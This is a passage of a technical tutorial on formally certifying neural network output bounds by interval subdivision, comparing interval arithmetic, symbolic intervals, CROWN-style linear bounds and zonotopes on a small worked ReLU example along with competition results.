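# Certifying the output bounds of neural networks by interval subdivision

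## What an output-bound certificate says and how subdivision produces one

An output-bound certificate is a checkable record showing that a neural network's output stays above, or below, a stated number for every input in a stated region. A neural network is a function with many constants that training has fitted to data. Engineers use neural networks to classify images and control vehicles, and some of these uses require a guarantee about every possible input, including untested ones. One way to get this guarantee is subdivision, which cuts the region into boxes, computes for each box an interval that must contain the output, and cuts a box again if its interval is too wide to show whether the bound holds.

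### Networks, boxes and margins

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write a layer as σ(Wz + b). Here z is the vector from the previous layer, W is the weight matrix, b is the bias vector, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. The network f is the composition of its layers. In a ReLU network, the activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which replaces negative numbers with 0. Each entry of a layer is called a neuron. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so outputs can be negative.

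A box is a product of closed intervals, one for each network input: l₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ u₁, l₂ ≤ x₂ ≤ u₂, and so on. Many regions of practical interest are boxes. The images in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than ε form a box with sides of length 2ε. The encounters in which another aircraft flies at between 0 and 500 mph and approaches from a stated range of angles also form a box.

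Most properties can be expressed through the sign of one number, the margin m(x), which must be positive (or, in the weaker version, nonnegative) for the property to hold at x. For example, if a controller's command f(x) must stay below 5, the margin is m(x) = 5 − f(x). The command stays below 5 on a box exactly when m is positive on the whole box, so an upper bound on the output is equivalent to a lower bound on the margin.

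A classifier has one output per label, and its answer is the label with the highest output. If the answer at the centre of the box is label i, it stays the same across the box when the margin yᵢ(x) − yⱼ(x) is positive for every other label j and every point x in the box. With ten labels, this means bounding nine margins from below, or just the smallest of them, m(x). A margin is zero where its two outputs tie.

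Some properties need the largest of several margins instead. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network scores five advisories and selects the one with the lowest score. One property is that the network never selects "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. This holds if at each such input some other advisory has a lower score, though which one may vary between inputs. The margin is therefore the largest of the four differences obtained by subtracting each other advisory's score from the score of "clear of conflict".

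A ReLU network can compute a maximum or a minimum, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, as Liu and colleagues point out. We can therefore append a few neurons to f to get a ReLU network whose single output is m. From here on, the task is always to find a lower bound on one output over one box.

### The example network

A very small network is enough to show most of what happens. It has one input, three hidden neurons and one output:

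N(x) = ReLU(x+1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x−1), for x in [−1, 1].

On this box x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x+1) is x + 1, and x − 1 is never positive, so ReLU(x−1) is 0. Therefore N(x) = x + 1 − 2·max(x, 0), which equals 1 + x for x ≤ 0 and 1 − x for x ≥ 0, or 1 − |x| on the whole box. N rises linearly from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, then falls linearly to 0 at x = 1. (Outside the box N is 0 everywhere.) The true range of the example network on [−1, 1] is therefore exactly [0, 1].

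The true range is known here, so we can see how far any computed bound is from it. For a network of realistic size, nobody knows the true range in advance.

### Why sampled points do not give a bound

Suppose we test whether N stays below 0.9 by evaluating it at four evenly spaced inputs, −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The outputs are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, all below 0.9, but the property is false because N(0) = 1.

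More samples would catch this particular failure, but no finite number catches all such failures, and we can use the example network N to show why. Given any network f on a box and any finite list of sample points, we can choose a value c for the first input that none of the samples has, and add the term h·N(k(x₁ − c)) to f. This term is a tent of height h centred on c. It is zero wherever x₁ is at least 1/k away from c, so if k is large enough, it is zero at every sample. The new network needs only a few extra neurons, agrees with f at every sample, and exceeds f by h on the slice x₁ = c. Because both networks give the same outputs at the sample points, those outputs alone cannot bound either network.

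*Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen, 2026) gives the same reason for looking inside the network: without strong assumptions, point values alone can be insufficient for guaranteed bounds, because networks can represent highly localized functions. A known limit on the slope is one such assumption. If the slope of N never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the four samples above do yield a bound, because every point of [−1, 1] is within 0.25 of a sample and so N cannot exceed 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. But a slope limit over the whole box is itself a claim about infinitely many points, and it must be proved from the weights.

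In practice, sampling can still give the right answer most of the time. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 round of VNN-COMP (the annual competition for neural network verifiers), samples the box, searches for extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the range it found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) count 204 properties that SobolBox reported as proved in the main track. Across all its answers, they count two that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. That is a decent record on those benchmarks, but a user still can't know from it whether the next answer is wrong.

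### Proved, refuted, undecided

A verifier can return three verdicts. *Proved* means the margin has the required sign on the whole box. *Refuted* comes with a counterexample, an input in the box where the margin has the wrong sign. *Undecided* means the tool ran out of time or its bounds were too loose. Competition reports call these "unsat", "sat" and "unknown", because the input file describes the conditions for a counterexample and the tool searches for an input that satisfies them, so "unsat" means that no counterexample exists.

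A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it decides every property, given enough time. Definitions vary, and Liu and colleagues treat termination as a separate requirement. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, explain soundness as the absence of missed violations and completeness as the absence of false alarms. On their account, a sound method may reject a safe network. A tool that can return "undecided" does not need to reject a network when its bound is inconclusive.

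An incorrect result is a much worse failure than an undecided one, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided instance earns 0, and an incorrect result loses 150.

### The basic loop

An enclosure is an interval, computed for a box, that is guaranteed to contain every output the network takes on that box. The simplest way to get one is to run the network on intervals in place of numbers, and there are tighter ways. Given any procedure for enclosures, subdivision looks like this, for a margin that must be positive:

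```
prove(X):
    compute an enclosure [lo, hi] of the margin m on the box X
    if lo > 0: record X as a proved leaf and return PROVED
    if m(x) ≤ 0 at some tested point x in X: return REFUTED with x
    if the budget is spent: record X as abandoned and return UNDECIDED
    cut X into two boxes X1 and X2 that together cover X
    return REFUTED if either half does, PROVED if both do, else UNDECIDED
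```

A leaf is a box that the loop does not split further, because it is proved, refuted or abandoned. The choice of which points to test and where to cut greatly affects the speed but does not affect the validity of a proof.

An enclosure that reaches below zero is not a refutation, because the overlap may come entirely from looseness in the bound. The loop therefore returns REFUTED only when it has an actual input as a counterexample. In tools with more elaborate bounds, the bounding step may similarly produce a candidate that is a counterexample for the approximation of the network but not for the network itself. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) calls such a candidate spurious, and the verifier then continues splitting.

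Here is the loop applied to the example network with the property "N(x) stays below 1.75". The margin is 1.75 − N(x), the enclosures come from plain interval arithmetic, and the tested point is the midpoint of each box.

| Box | Enclosure of N | Enclosure of the margin | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | [−0.25, 3.75] | margin at 0 is 0.75; split |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0.75, 1.75] | proved |
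| [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | [−0.25, 2.75] | margin at 0.5 is 1.25; split |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 1.5] | [0.25, 1.75] | proved |
| [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | [0.75, 2.25] | proved |

The loop proves the bound of 1.75 after computing five enclosures and splitting twice, ending with three leaves. The first enclosure, [−2, 2], is four times as wide as the true range. The leaf enclosures are still loose, but together they show that N is at most 1.5, which is enough. The certificate consists of the network, the box, the number 1.75 and the three leaves with their enclosures. If the property had been "N(x) stays below 0.9", the loop would have stopped at the first midpoint, with x = 0 as the counterexample.

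The loop is sound, meaning that if it returns PROVED for a box B, the margin m is positive on all of B. To prove this, let x be any point of B. Each cut produces two boxes that cover the box they came from, so the leaves cover B and x lies in some leaf L. Because the loop returned PROVED, the enclosure for L has a lower end lo > 0. The enclosure is valid, meaning that it contains every value of m on L, so m(x) ≥ lo > 0.

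The argument requires every enclosure to be valid and the leaves to cover the box. In a real computation, a valid enclosure must account for floating-point rounding. The pieces need not be boxes, so the same proof applies when a verifier splits the problem by whether a chosen ReLU is active or inactive. Ugare and colleagues work through such a case, in which the property is that one output plus 14 is nonnegative over the unit square. The first lower bound on that sum is −7, and after four splits all five leaves have lower bounds of zero or more.

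Whether the loop finishes depends on the smallest margin on the box. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) show in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* that cutting every input range into n equal parts keeps the total overestimate to at most 2Lw/n, where w is the width of the original box and L is a constant that depends on the network. Increasing n can therefore make the enclosures as tight as needed. If the smallest margin is positive, the loop ends with a proof, provided that the cuts shrink the boxes in every direction. If it is negative, the margin is also negative on a small neighbourhood, because the network is continuous, and the loop eventually tests a midpoint there as long as it eventually processes every box. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the loop may never finish. For example, "N(x) is never negative" is true, but N equals zero at both ends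 of the box, and with plain intervals the loop can split near x = 1 without end.

A procedure that is guaranteed to finish can still take far too long. Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so we should expect the running time in the worst case to grow steeply with the size of the network.

### From interval analysis to current verifiers

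The ingredients of this method all originated outside neural network research. Ramon Moore's book *Interval Analysis* (1966) turned scattered earlier work on calculating with ranges into a general method for automatic error bounds. Others then combined intervals with branch and bound, a search scheme that computes a bound for a problem, discards the problem if the bound settles it, and otherwise divides it into smaller problems. Mathematicians have also relied on interval arithmetic in proofs, including Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on the packing of spheres.

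Wang and colleagues applied interval subdivision to ReLU networks in 2018 with a tool named ReluVal. They illustrate it with a toy steering network that has two inputs, the distance and approach angle of an intruder, and whose output must not exceed 20. Plain interval arithmetic encloses the output in [0, 22], which is inconclusive. Bisecting the inputs once tightens the enclosure to [2, 20], which proves that the output stays within the limit. Propagating linear formulas through the layers instead of numbers gives [6, 16] without any splitting. ReluVal combines both techniques, and Wang and colleagues report that on the ACAS Xu networks it is on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, the solver-based tool of Katz and colleagues. These networks have only five inputs, which makes them well suited to subdivision.

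The developers also describe ReluVal as, to the best of their knowledge, the first system to use interval arithmetic for formal guarantees of this kind. That claim does not cover the idea of refining a bound that is too coarse, which appeared eight years earlier in NEVER, a tool that Pulina and Tacchella published in 2010. Meng and colleagues list NEVER first in their table of verifiers and mark it as using iterative refinement.

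By 2026, subdivision is mostly a component of larger verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that the best-performing tools in that year's competition run on graphics processors and combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation, a method related to interval arithmetic that gives tighter bounds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, works this way. PyRAT, which came third, splits the inputs on small networks and the ReLU neurons on larger ones.

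The contribution of splitting is hard to isolate, but comparing two entrants gives some indication. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 544 properties in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. Both use the same family of linear bounds, but other techniques in α,β-CROWN account for part of the gap, and SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

The entrant most similar to the loop above was Agate, an early implementation that combines plain interval bounds with input splitting. It proved 254 properties but finished last with a score of zero. The score is weak evidence about the method because a late bug made Agate's counterexamples invalid, and the organisers counted 955 results as incorrect or missing a counterexample.

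## Bounding the output over one box

The subdivision loop computes an enclosure for every box it visits. Loose enclosures are quicker to compute but force more splits. The fastest method is interval bound propagation, which computes an interval for each neuron, layer by layer from input to output. Tighter methods also track how each neuron depends on the input.

### Interval bound propagation

We can describe an interval by its centre and its radius, which is half its width. If the inputs to an affine layer z = Wx + b have intervals with centres c and radii r, both vectors, then the intervals for z have centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. This is because each input is xⱼ = cⱼ + dⱼ, where the deviation dⱼ has size at most rⱼ, so the i-th output deviates from its centre by the sum of the terms Wᵢⱼdⱼ. The sum reaches its maximum, the i-th entry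 of |W|r, when every dⱼ has size rⱼ and the same sign as Wᵢⱼ. Since some input in the box attains this maximum, each output interval, taken alone, is as narrow as possible.

A nondecreasing activation σ maps the interval [l, u] to [σ(l), σ(u)], so we only need to evaluate σ at the two ends. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) states this rule for any nondecreasing function, which covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, minimum and maximum. For a function that rises and falls, such as sine, we also need to check for peaks and troughs inside the interval.

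For the example network on [−1, 1], the input has centre 0 and radius 1. The three hidden neurons have weight 1 and biases 1, 0 and −1, so before the ReLU their centres are 1, 0 and −1 and their radii are all 1. The ReLU turns their intervals [0, 2], [−1, 1] and [−2, 0] into [0, 2], [0, 1] and [0, 0], which have centres 1, 0.5 and 0 and radii 1, 0.5 and 0. The output weights are 1, −2 and 1, so the output has centre 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 and radius 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, which gives the enclosure [−2, 2].

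The same steps on the two halves give:

| Box | ReLU(x+1) | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x−1) | Enclosure of N | True range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−1, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [−2, 2] | [0, 1] |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [1, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [−1, 2] | [0, 1] |

### The dependency problem

N can reach −2, the lower end of [−2, 2], only if ReLU(x+1) is 0 while ReLU(x) is 1, which requires x = −1 and x = 1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it treats the neurons as independent, although they all share the same x. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates this dependency problem with a simpler example, x − x on [0, 1], which interval arithmetic evaluates as [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] instead of 0.

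On [−1, 0] only one neuron of the example network varies, so the enclosure is exact. On [0, 1] two neurons vary. The term x + 1 has width 1 and the term −2x has width 2. Their sum, 1 − x, has width 1 because the terms partly cancel, but interval arithmetic adds the widths and gets 3.

Depth makes this worse, even without any ReLU. Suppose one layer computes p = x + y and q = x − y for x and y in [−1, 1], and the next layer computes (p + q)/2, which is just x. Both p and q range over [−2, 2], so interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for the second layer's output, twice as wide as the true range [−1, 1]. The pairs (p, q) that can occur form a tilted square, and interval arithmetic wraps that square in a larger upright one, which numerical analysts call the wrapping effect.

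*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) estimates how fast the bounds from interval bound propagation grow with depth. It considers the box with sides [−1, 1] passed through k random orthogonal layers (rotations, possibly with reflections) of n neurons each. The smallest box around the true result has a radius of about √(2n/π), however many layers there are, while interval bound propagation gives a radius of about (√(2n/π))^k. With 100 neurons and five layers, that is about 32,000 instead of 8. Trained networks are not random rotations, so this estimate shows only how loose the bounds can get, but the experiments below find similar growth in some trained networks.

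The enclosure also depends on which network represents the function. Baader and colleagues show two networks that compute the same function, a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 between x = 0 and x = 1. Interval arithmetic on [0, 1] gives [0, 3/2] for one network and the exact range [0, 1] for the other. We can also rewrite the example network to get its exact range. The function ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) equals N(x) for every x, and on [−1, 1] its interval enclosure is ReLU(1 − [0, 1] − [0, 1]) = ReLU([−1, 1]) = [0, 1]. Anyone who rewrites a network this way must also prove that the two versions agree, because the certificate has to apply to the original.

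### Smaller boxes give narrower enclosures

Subdivision works because interval bound propagation has two properties. One is inclusion isotonicity, which means that if box A lies inside box B, the enclosure for A lies inside the enclosure for B. Each step has this property, so the whole pass does too. In the table, [0, 1] and [−1, 2] both lie inside [−2, 2], so splitting did not loosen the bounds.

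Isotonicity also gives a short proof that the enclosures are valid. On a box containing only the point x, the interval pass is an ordinary evaluation and returns f(x). If x lies in B, then by isotonicity f(x) lies inside the enclosure for B. Gründler and colleagues cite a general form of this argument as the fundamental theorem of interval analysis.

The other property is that the output interval is at most C times as wide as the box, where C is the product of the matrices |W| over all layers (or its largest row sum, if there are several inputs or outputs). This holds because an affine layer multiplies the radii by |W| and a ReLU never widens an interval. For the example network, C = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For boxes within [−1, 1], the neuron ReLU(x−1) is always zero, so the output interval is at most 3 times as wide as the box.

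Halving a box halves the ceiling but does not always halve the width of the enclosure. For the example network, the enclosure has width 4 on [−1, 1] and width 3 on [0, 1]. On any part of [0, 1], the enclosure is exactly three times as wide as the box, so each further halving of the box also halves the enclosure's width. Near the peak, on [−h, h], the enclosure is [1 − 3h, 1 + h], while the true range is [1 − h, 1].

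Subdivision can still be slow despite this ceiling, because C can be very large in a deep network and halving a box along all d inputs produces 2ᵈ pieces. This is the main reason for spending more time on each box.

### The mean-value form

A limit on the slope turns a sampled value into a bound, and the mean-value form applies this to a single box. It evaluates the network at the centre c and adds the largest change that the slopes on the box allow:

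f(x) ∈ f(c) + G·(X − c) for every x in the box X,

where G is a vector of intervals containing every slope that matters on X, one for each input. A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, but the formula holds anyway. For any two numbers s and t, ReLU(t) − ReLU(s) equals θ(t − s) for some θ between 0 and 1. If neither number is negative, θ can be 1, and if neither is positive, θ can be 0. To get G, we therefore multiply the weight matrices together and insert, for each neuron between two layers, the factor 1 if it is active on the whole box, 0 if it is inactive, and the interval [0, 1] if its sign can change. An ordinary interval pass has already shown which case applies.

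On [0, 1] the neurons ReLU(x+1) and ReLU(x) are active and ReLU(x−1) is inactive. The inputs to ReLU(x) and ReLU(x−1) each reach zero at one end of the box, but this does not affect the result in exact arithmetic. The slope is 1 − 2 = −1, the value at the centre is N(0.5) = 0.5, and the enclosure is 0.5 − [−0.5, 0.5] = [0, 1], which is exact. On [−1, 1] the input to ReLU(x) changes sign, so G = 1 − 2·[0, 1] = [−1, 1]. With N(0) = 1 the enclosure is 1 + [−1, 1] = [0, 2], half as wide as the plain one.

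If the slope interval for an input does not contain zero, the function is monotone in that input, and we only need to examine the two ends of that input's range. ReluVal, the 2018 tool of Wang and colleagues, also uses slope intervals to decide which input to cut. Gründler and colleagues compute interval Jacobians (matrices of slope intervals) to certify integrals of a network's derivatives.

The form gives loose bounds on wide boxes with many unstable neurons. For the one-neuron network ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], it gives 0 + [0, 1]·[−1, 1] = [−1, 1], while plain interval arithmetic gives [0, 1]. Both enclosures contain the true range, so their intersection does too, and it makes sense to compute both.

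With a smooth activation such as tanh, the slope interval narrows as the box shrinks, and the excess width falls with the square of the box width. With ReLU, the slope interval does not narrow this way if the box contains a kink. On [−h, h] the example network's slope interval stays [−1, 1] however small h is, so the enclosure is [1 − h, 1 + h] and the excess is proportional to h. On boxes without a kink, the excess is zero.

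### Symbolic intervals

ReluVal stores a lower and an upper linear expression in the network's inputs for each neuron, and substitutes the ends of the box only to compute a numerical bound. An affine layer combines the expressions exactly. A stable neuron either passes its expressions on unchanged or replaces them with zero.

On [0, 1] the three neurons become x + 1, x and 0. The output expression is (x + 1) − 2x = 1 − x, which is exactly N(x) on that box, and its range is [0, 1]. The cancellation that was lost in interval arithmetic now happens in the algebra. On [−1, 0] the expression is x + 1, which is also exact.

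Symbolic intervals can lose precision at an unstable neuron, because the ReLU of a linear expression that changes sign is not linear. ReluVal can then bound the ReLU by constants. On [−1, 1] it replaces ReLU(x) with the interval [0, 1], so the output lies between x + 1 − 2 and x + 1. The enclosure is then [−2, 2], no better than before. Symbolic intervals therefore help once subdivision has made most neurons stable. Proving the example network's bound of 1.75 takes five enclosures with plain intervals but three with symbolic ones, because a single cut makes the symbolic enclosures exact on both halves of [−1, 1].

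### Linear lower and upper bounds

Instead of dropping the formula at an unstable neuron, we can bound the ReLU between two straight lines. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, call their version CROWN. For a neuron whose input y ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, they use

a·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), with any slope a between 0 and 1.

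The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph on [l, u], and the lower line passes through the origin. CROWN uses similar pairs of lines for tanh, sigmoid and arctan. DeepPoly is a closely related method that also bounds each neuron by linear expressions.

CROWN works backwards from the output, which it first writes as a linear expression in the last hidden layer. It then replaces each ReLU with one of its two lines. For a lower bound on the output, it uses the lower line where the coefficient is positive and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. It substitutes the affine layer below and repeats until only the inputs remain. This gives a linear bound, f(x) ≥ αᵀx + β, that holds on the whole box. The minimum of this bound can be computed without a search by setting each input to its lowest value if its coefficient is positive and its highest value if it is negative. Li,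 Zhong and colleagues (2026) write out this calculation in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

The example network on [−1, 1] has one unstable neuron, ReLU(x), with l = −1 and u = 1. Its coefficient is −2, so the lower bound on N uses the upper line (x + 1)/2:

N(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1) = 0.

The upper bound on N uses the lower line ax:

N(x) ≤ (x + 1) − 2ax = 1 + (1 − 2a)x,

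and the maximum of this over the box is 1 + |1 − 2a|. With a = 0 or a = 1 the enclosure is [0, 2]. With a = 1/2 it is [0, 1], the exact range, without any splitting.

Zhang and colleagues set the lower line's slope a to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, to minimise the area between the line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, uses a = u/(u − l), which is 1/2 here. In their experiments on large image classifiers, the area rule certified perturbations 19 to 26 percent larger on average than Fast-Lin's, but on this box Fast-Lin's slope is better. The area rule sets each slope from that neuron's bounds alone, while the best slope also depends on how the neuron's output is used in the rest of the network. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a tool can search for a good one. Gründler and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN optimises its bound propagation.

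The area rule also breaks inclusion isotonicity, so subdividing a box can produce a looser bound. For the single neuron ReLU(x), the rule picks a = 0 on [−1, 0.9], and the lower bound is 0. On the smaller box [−0.5, 0.9], it picks a = 1, and the lower bound is −0.5. This is confusing when debugging a verifier, but intersecting each new enclosure with the one for the parent box fixes it.

### Zonotopes and affine arithmetic

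Affine arithmetic writes every neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, each ranging over [−1, 1]. The neurons share these symbols, so the representation records which neurons vary together. The set of values that a layer can take in this form is a zonotope, a box that a linear map has stretched and tilted.

Krukowski and colleagues give a small example. Let A = 1 + x + 2y and B = 1 − x − 2y + z, with x, y and z in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic puts A + B in [−5, 9]. Affine arithmetic first adds the expressions, which leaves 2 + z, and returns [1, 3].

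Affine layers cause no loss. At an unstable ReLU the method picks a slope and adds a new noise symbol for the error. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, use the slope λ = u/(u − l), for which ReLU(y) lies between λy and λy + λ|l|. On [−1, 1] the input of the example network is x = ε₁, and ReLU(x) becomes 0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂. The output is then

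1 + ε₁ − 2·(0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂) = 0.5 − 0.5ε₂,

which has the exact range [0, 1]. The slope matters here as well. Krukowski and colleagues use a different formula, which they chose partly by experiment, and on this neuron it gives a slope of 1/4. The output enclosure is then [−1, 1.5].

Unlike CROWN's lines, zonotopes let several later neurons that depend on the same unstable ReLU share its new error symbol, so the errors can cancel. However, a zonotope must use the same slope for both the lower and the upper bound.

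### What each method costs

For a network with d inputs, m layers of n neurons each, and one output, the work per box is as follows, up to constant factors. Every method gives the exact range [0, 1] on [−1, 0], so the table omits that box.

| Method | Work per box | N on [−1, 1] | N on [0, 1] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain intervals | mn² | [−2, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| Mean-value form | mn² | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
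| Symbolic intervals | d·mn² | [−2, 2] | [0, 1] |
| Linear bounds, area rule | m²n³ | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
| Linear bounds, slope u/(u − l) | m²n³ | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Zonotopes, slope u/(u − l) | up to m²n³ | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

Plain intervals need two matrix–vector products per layer, one for the centres and one for the radii. They suit shallow networks with few inputs and boxes that are already small, as well as networks trained using interval bounds. Krukowski and colleagues found that the advantage of affine arithmetic over plain intervals shrank as the perturbation used in such training grew, although large perturbations also made it harder to train an accurate network.

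The mean-value form adds an evaluation at the centre and a backward pass for the slopes, for a total of about five matrix–vector products per layer. This extra computation is worthwhile when most neurons are stable.

Symbolic intervals store d coefficients for every neuron. This takes little memory and computation for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but a lot for the thousands of pixels in an image.

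A backward method does not depend on d until its last step, so linear bounds suit networks with many inputs. Zhang and colleagues' figure of m²n³ includes a separate backward pass for each hidden layer, because the two lines that bound a ReLU depend on the interval for its input. We can avoid most of this work by taking the hidden intervals from a plain interval pass and running a single backward pass for the margin. This reduces the operation count to about mn² but gives a looser bound. In 2018 CROWN needed about a minute on one processor core to certify a network with more than 10,000 neurons. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can now process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, so the time per box has fallen far more than we would expect from the operation count.

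Zonotopes take less computation as the boxes shrink, because they gain one noise symbol for each unstable neuron and a small box has few of these. On their medium and large image networks, Krukowski and colleagues found that the bounds from affine arithmetic were close to the range they got by sampling 1,000 points. They also tried doubleton arithmetic, a more elaborate representation from the study of differential equations. Its bounds were almost identical to those from affine arithmetic, but it was too slow even for a small convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 images.

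Szász and Bánhelyi measured several of these methods on six trained networks. Two of the networks, with input intervals 0.02 wide, gave these average output widths:

| Method | 3 layers of 50 | 4 layers of 1,024 | Processor time, larger network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain intervals | 4.70 | 1,088.51 | 0.058 s |
| Affine arithmetic | 0.89 | 9.35 | 0.093 s |
| Symbolic propagation | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.092 s |

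Affine arithmetic narrows the larger network's output bounds by a factor of more than 100 and takes less than twice as long. When the input intervals are 0.1 wide, the factor is only about 6, which would be expected if more neurons become unstable.

The gap between the last two rows is harder to believe. The symbolic propagation in the table adds a new variable at each unstable ReLU, unlike ReluVal's, and its published formulas describe the same set as those for affine arithmetic. In exact arithmetic the widths should therefore be equal, but on one six-layer network with the wider inputs they are 0.41 and 131.77. The difference must come from the error terms or the implementation, so the table is evidence for tracking dependencies but not for preferring one of these two forms.

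### The limits of a single pass

Two theorems bear on whether a designer could avoid all this by choosing a network on which plain intervals are already tight. They appear at first to conflict.

Baader and colleagues prove that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose plain interval enclosure, on every box in the region, has both ends within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. They build the network by cutting f into thin horizontal slices and representing each slice by a clipped sum of small bumps. The clipping keeps the interval error of a slice within the slice's height, and at most four slices contribute any error. The theorem lets the network be chosen freely, with no limit on its size, so it does not help certify a network that has already been trained. The proof also does not provide a way to train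 a network with this property.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that plain interval arithmetic cannot fully certify any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, on a dataset of three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 have the label −1, and the point 0 has the label +1. A network classifies a point by the sign of its output. The points are 2 apart, so intervals of radius ε around them do not touch if ε < 1. A network is fully certified, or "completely provable" in the paper's terms, if one plain interval pass over each of the three intervals proves the right sign for every ε < 1.

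The proof is by contradiction. A completely provable network f would be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity f(−1) = 0, and for the same reason f(1) = 0. By the paper's central theorem, if a ReLU network has the same value at both ends of an interval, then the plain enclosure on some closed interval strictly inside it contains that value. So there is an interval [a, b] inside (−1, 1) whose enclosure contains 0. This interval fits inside [−ε, ε] for some ε < 1, and by isotonicity the enclosure on [−ε, ε] also contains 0. The pass therefore fails to prove that f is positive there. The dependency problem causes this failure. To rise and come back down, a ReLU network has to add a rising and a falling function of the same input, and plain interval arithmetic treats the two as independent.

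The classifier ReLU(x+3) − 2·ReLU(x) − 2 illustrates the loss. It gives −1, 1 and −1 at the three points and equals 1 − |x| on [−3, 3], so it has the right sign within ε of each point for every ε < 1. Its plain enclosure on [−ε, ε] is [1 − 3ε, 1 + ε], which is positive only for ε < 1/3. A better design can raise that threshold, but by the theorem, none can raise it to 1.

The two theorems are compatible because the theorem of Baader and colleagues lets the network depend on the radius, while the other concerns a single network for all radii below 1. For a radius of 0.9, the function 1 − |x| is at least 0.1 away from zero on all three intervals, so with δ = 0.05 their theorem supplies a network that one pass certifies at that radius. A radius of 0.99 requires a smaller δ and so, in general, another network. No single network can work for all radii below 1, because the margin shrinks to zero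 as the radius approaches 1.

For networks with one hidden layer, the limit is stricter and applies even at a fixed radius. Mirman and colleagues place points 2 apart with alternating labels and show that no such network can be provable at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of them. For a radius of 1/2, that means nine or more points.

Both results concern a single pass of plain interval arithmetic over the whole interval, so they do not cover the mean-value form. For the classifier above, the mean-value form gives [1 − ε, 1 + ε] around 0 and the exact range around −2 and 2, so it proves the output's sign around all three points for every ε < 1 without splitting.

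Subdivision is also outside their scope, because the loop requires positive enclosures only on pieces that cover [−ε, ε], not on the whole interval, and the ceiling on the width ensures that small enough pieces have enclosures as tight as necessary. For ε = 0.9, plain intervals on the full interval give [−1.7, 1.9]. Bisection with plain intervals proves that the classifier is positive after five cuts, at 0, 0.45, 0.675, 0.7875 and 0.84375. The lowest bound on the six resulting pieces is 0.04375, against a true minimum of 0.1. Boetius and colleagues state more generally that interval arithmetic alone is incomplete but becomes complete when combined with bisection of the input in first-in, first-out order, unless the smallest margin is exactly zero.

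## Choosing which boxes to split, and how

The basic loop does not specify which waiting box to take next, which input to cut, or where to cut it. These choices can change the number of boxes from a handful to millions, and some plausible rules keep the loop from ever finishing.

### Splitting only where the bound fails

Suppose we want to prove that the example network satisfies N(x) ≥ −0.01 on [−1, 1], using plain intervals and halving. On [−1, 0] the lower bound is 0, so one box is enough. On a box [a, b] inside [0, 1], the lower bound is (a + 1) − 2b, which is below the true minimum, 1 − b, by exactly the width of the box. Therefore only the boxes near x = 1 have to be narrow.

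| Box split | Lower bound on N | Leaves produced | Lower bound on each leaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−1, 1] | −2 | [−1, 0] | 0 |
| [0, 1] | −1 | [0, 1/2] | 0 |
| [1/2, 1] | −1/2 | [1/2, 3/4] | 0 |
| [3/4, 1] | −1/4 | [3/4, 7/8] | 0 |
| [7/8, 1] | −1/8 | [7/8, 15/16] | 0 |
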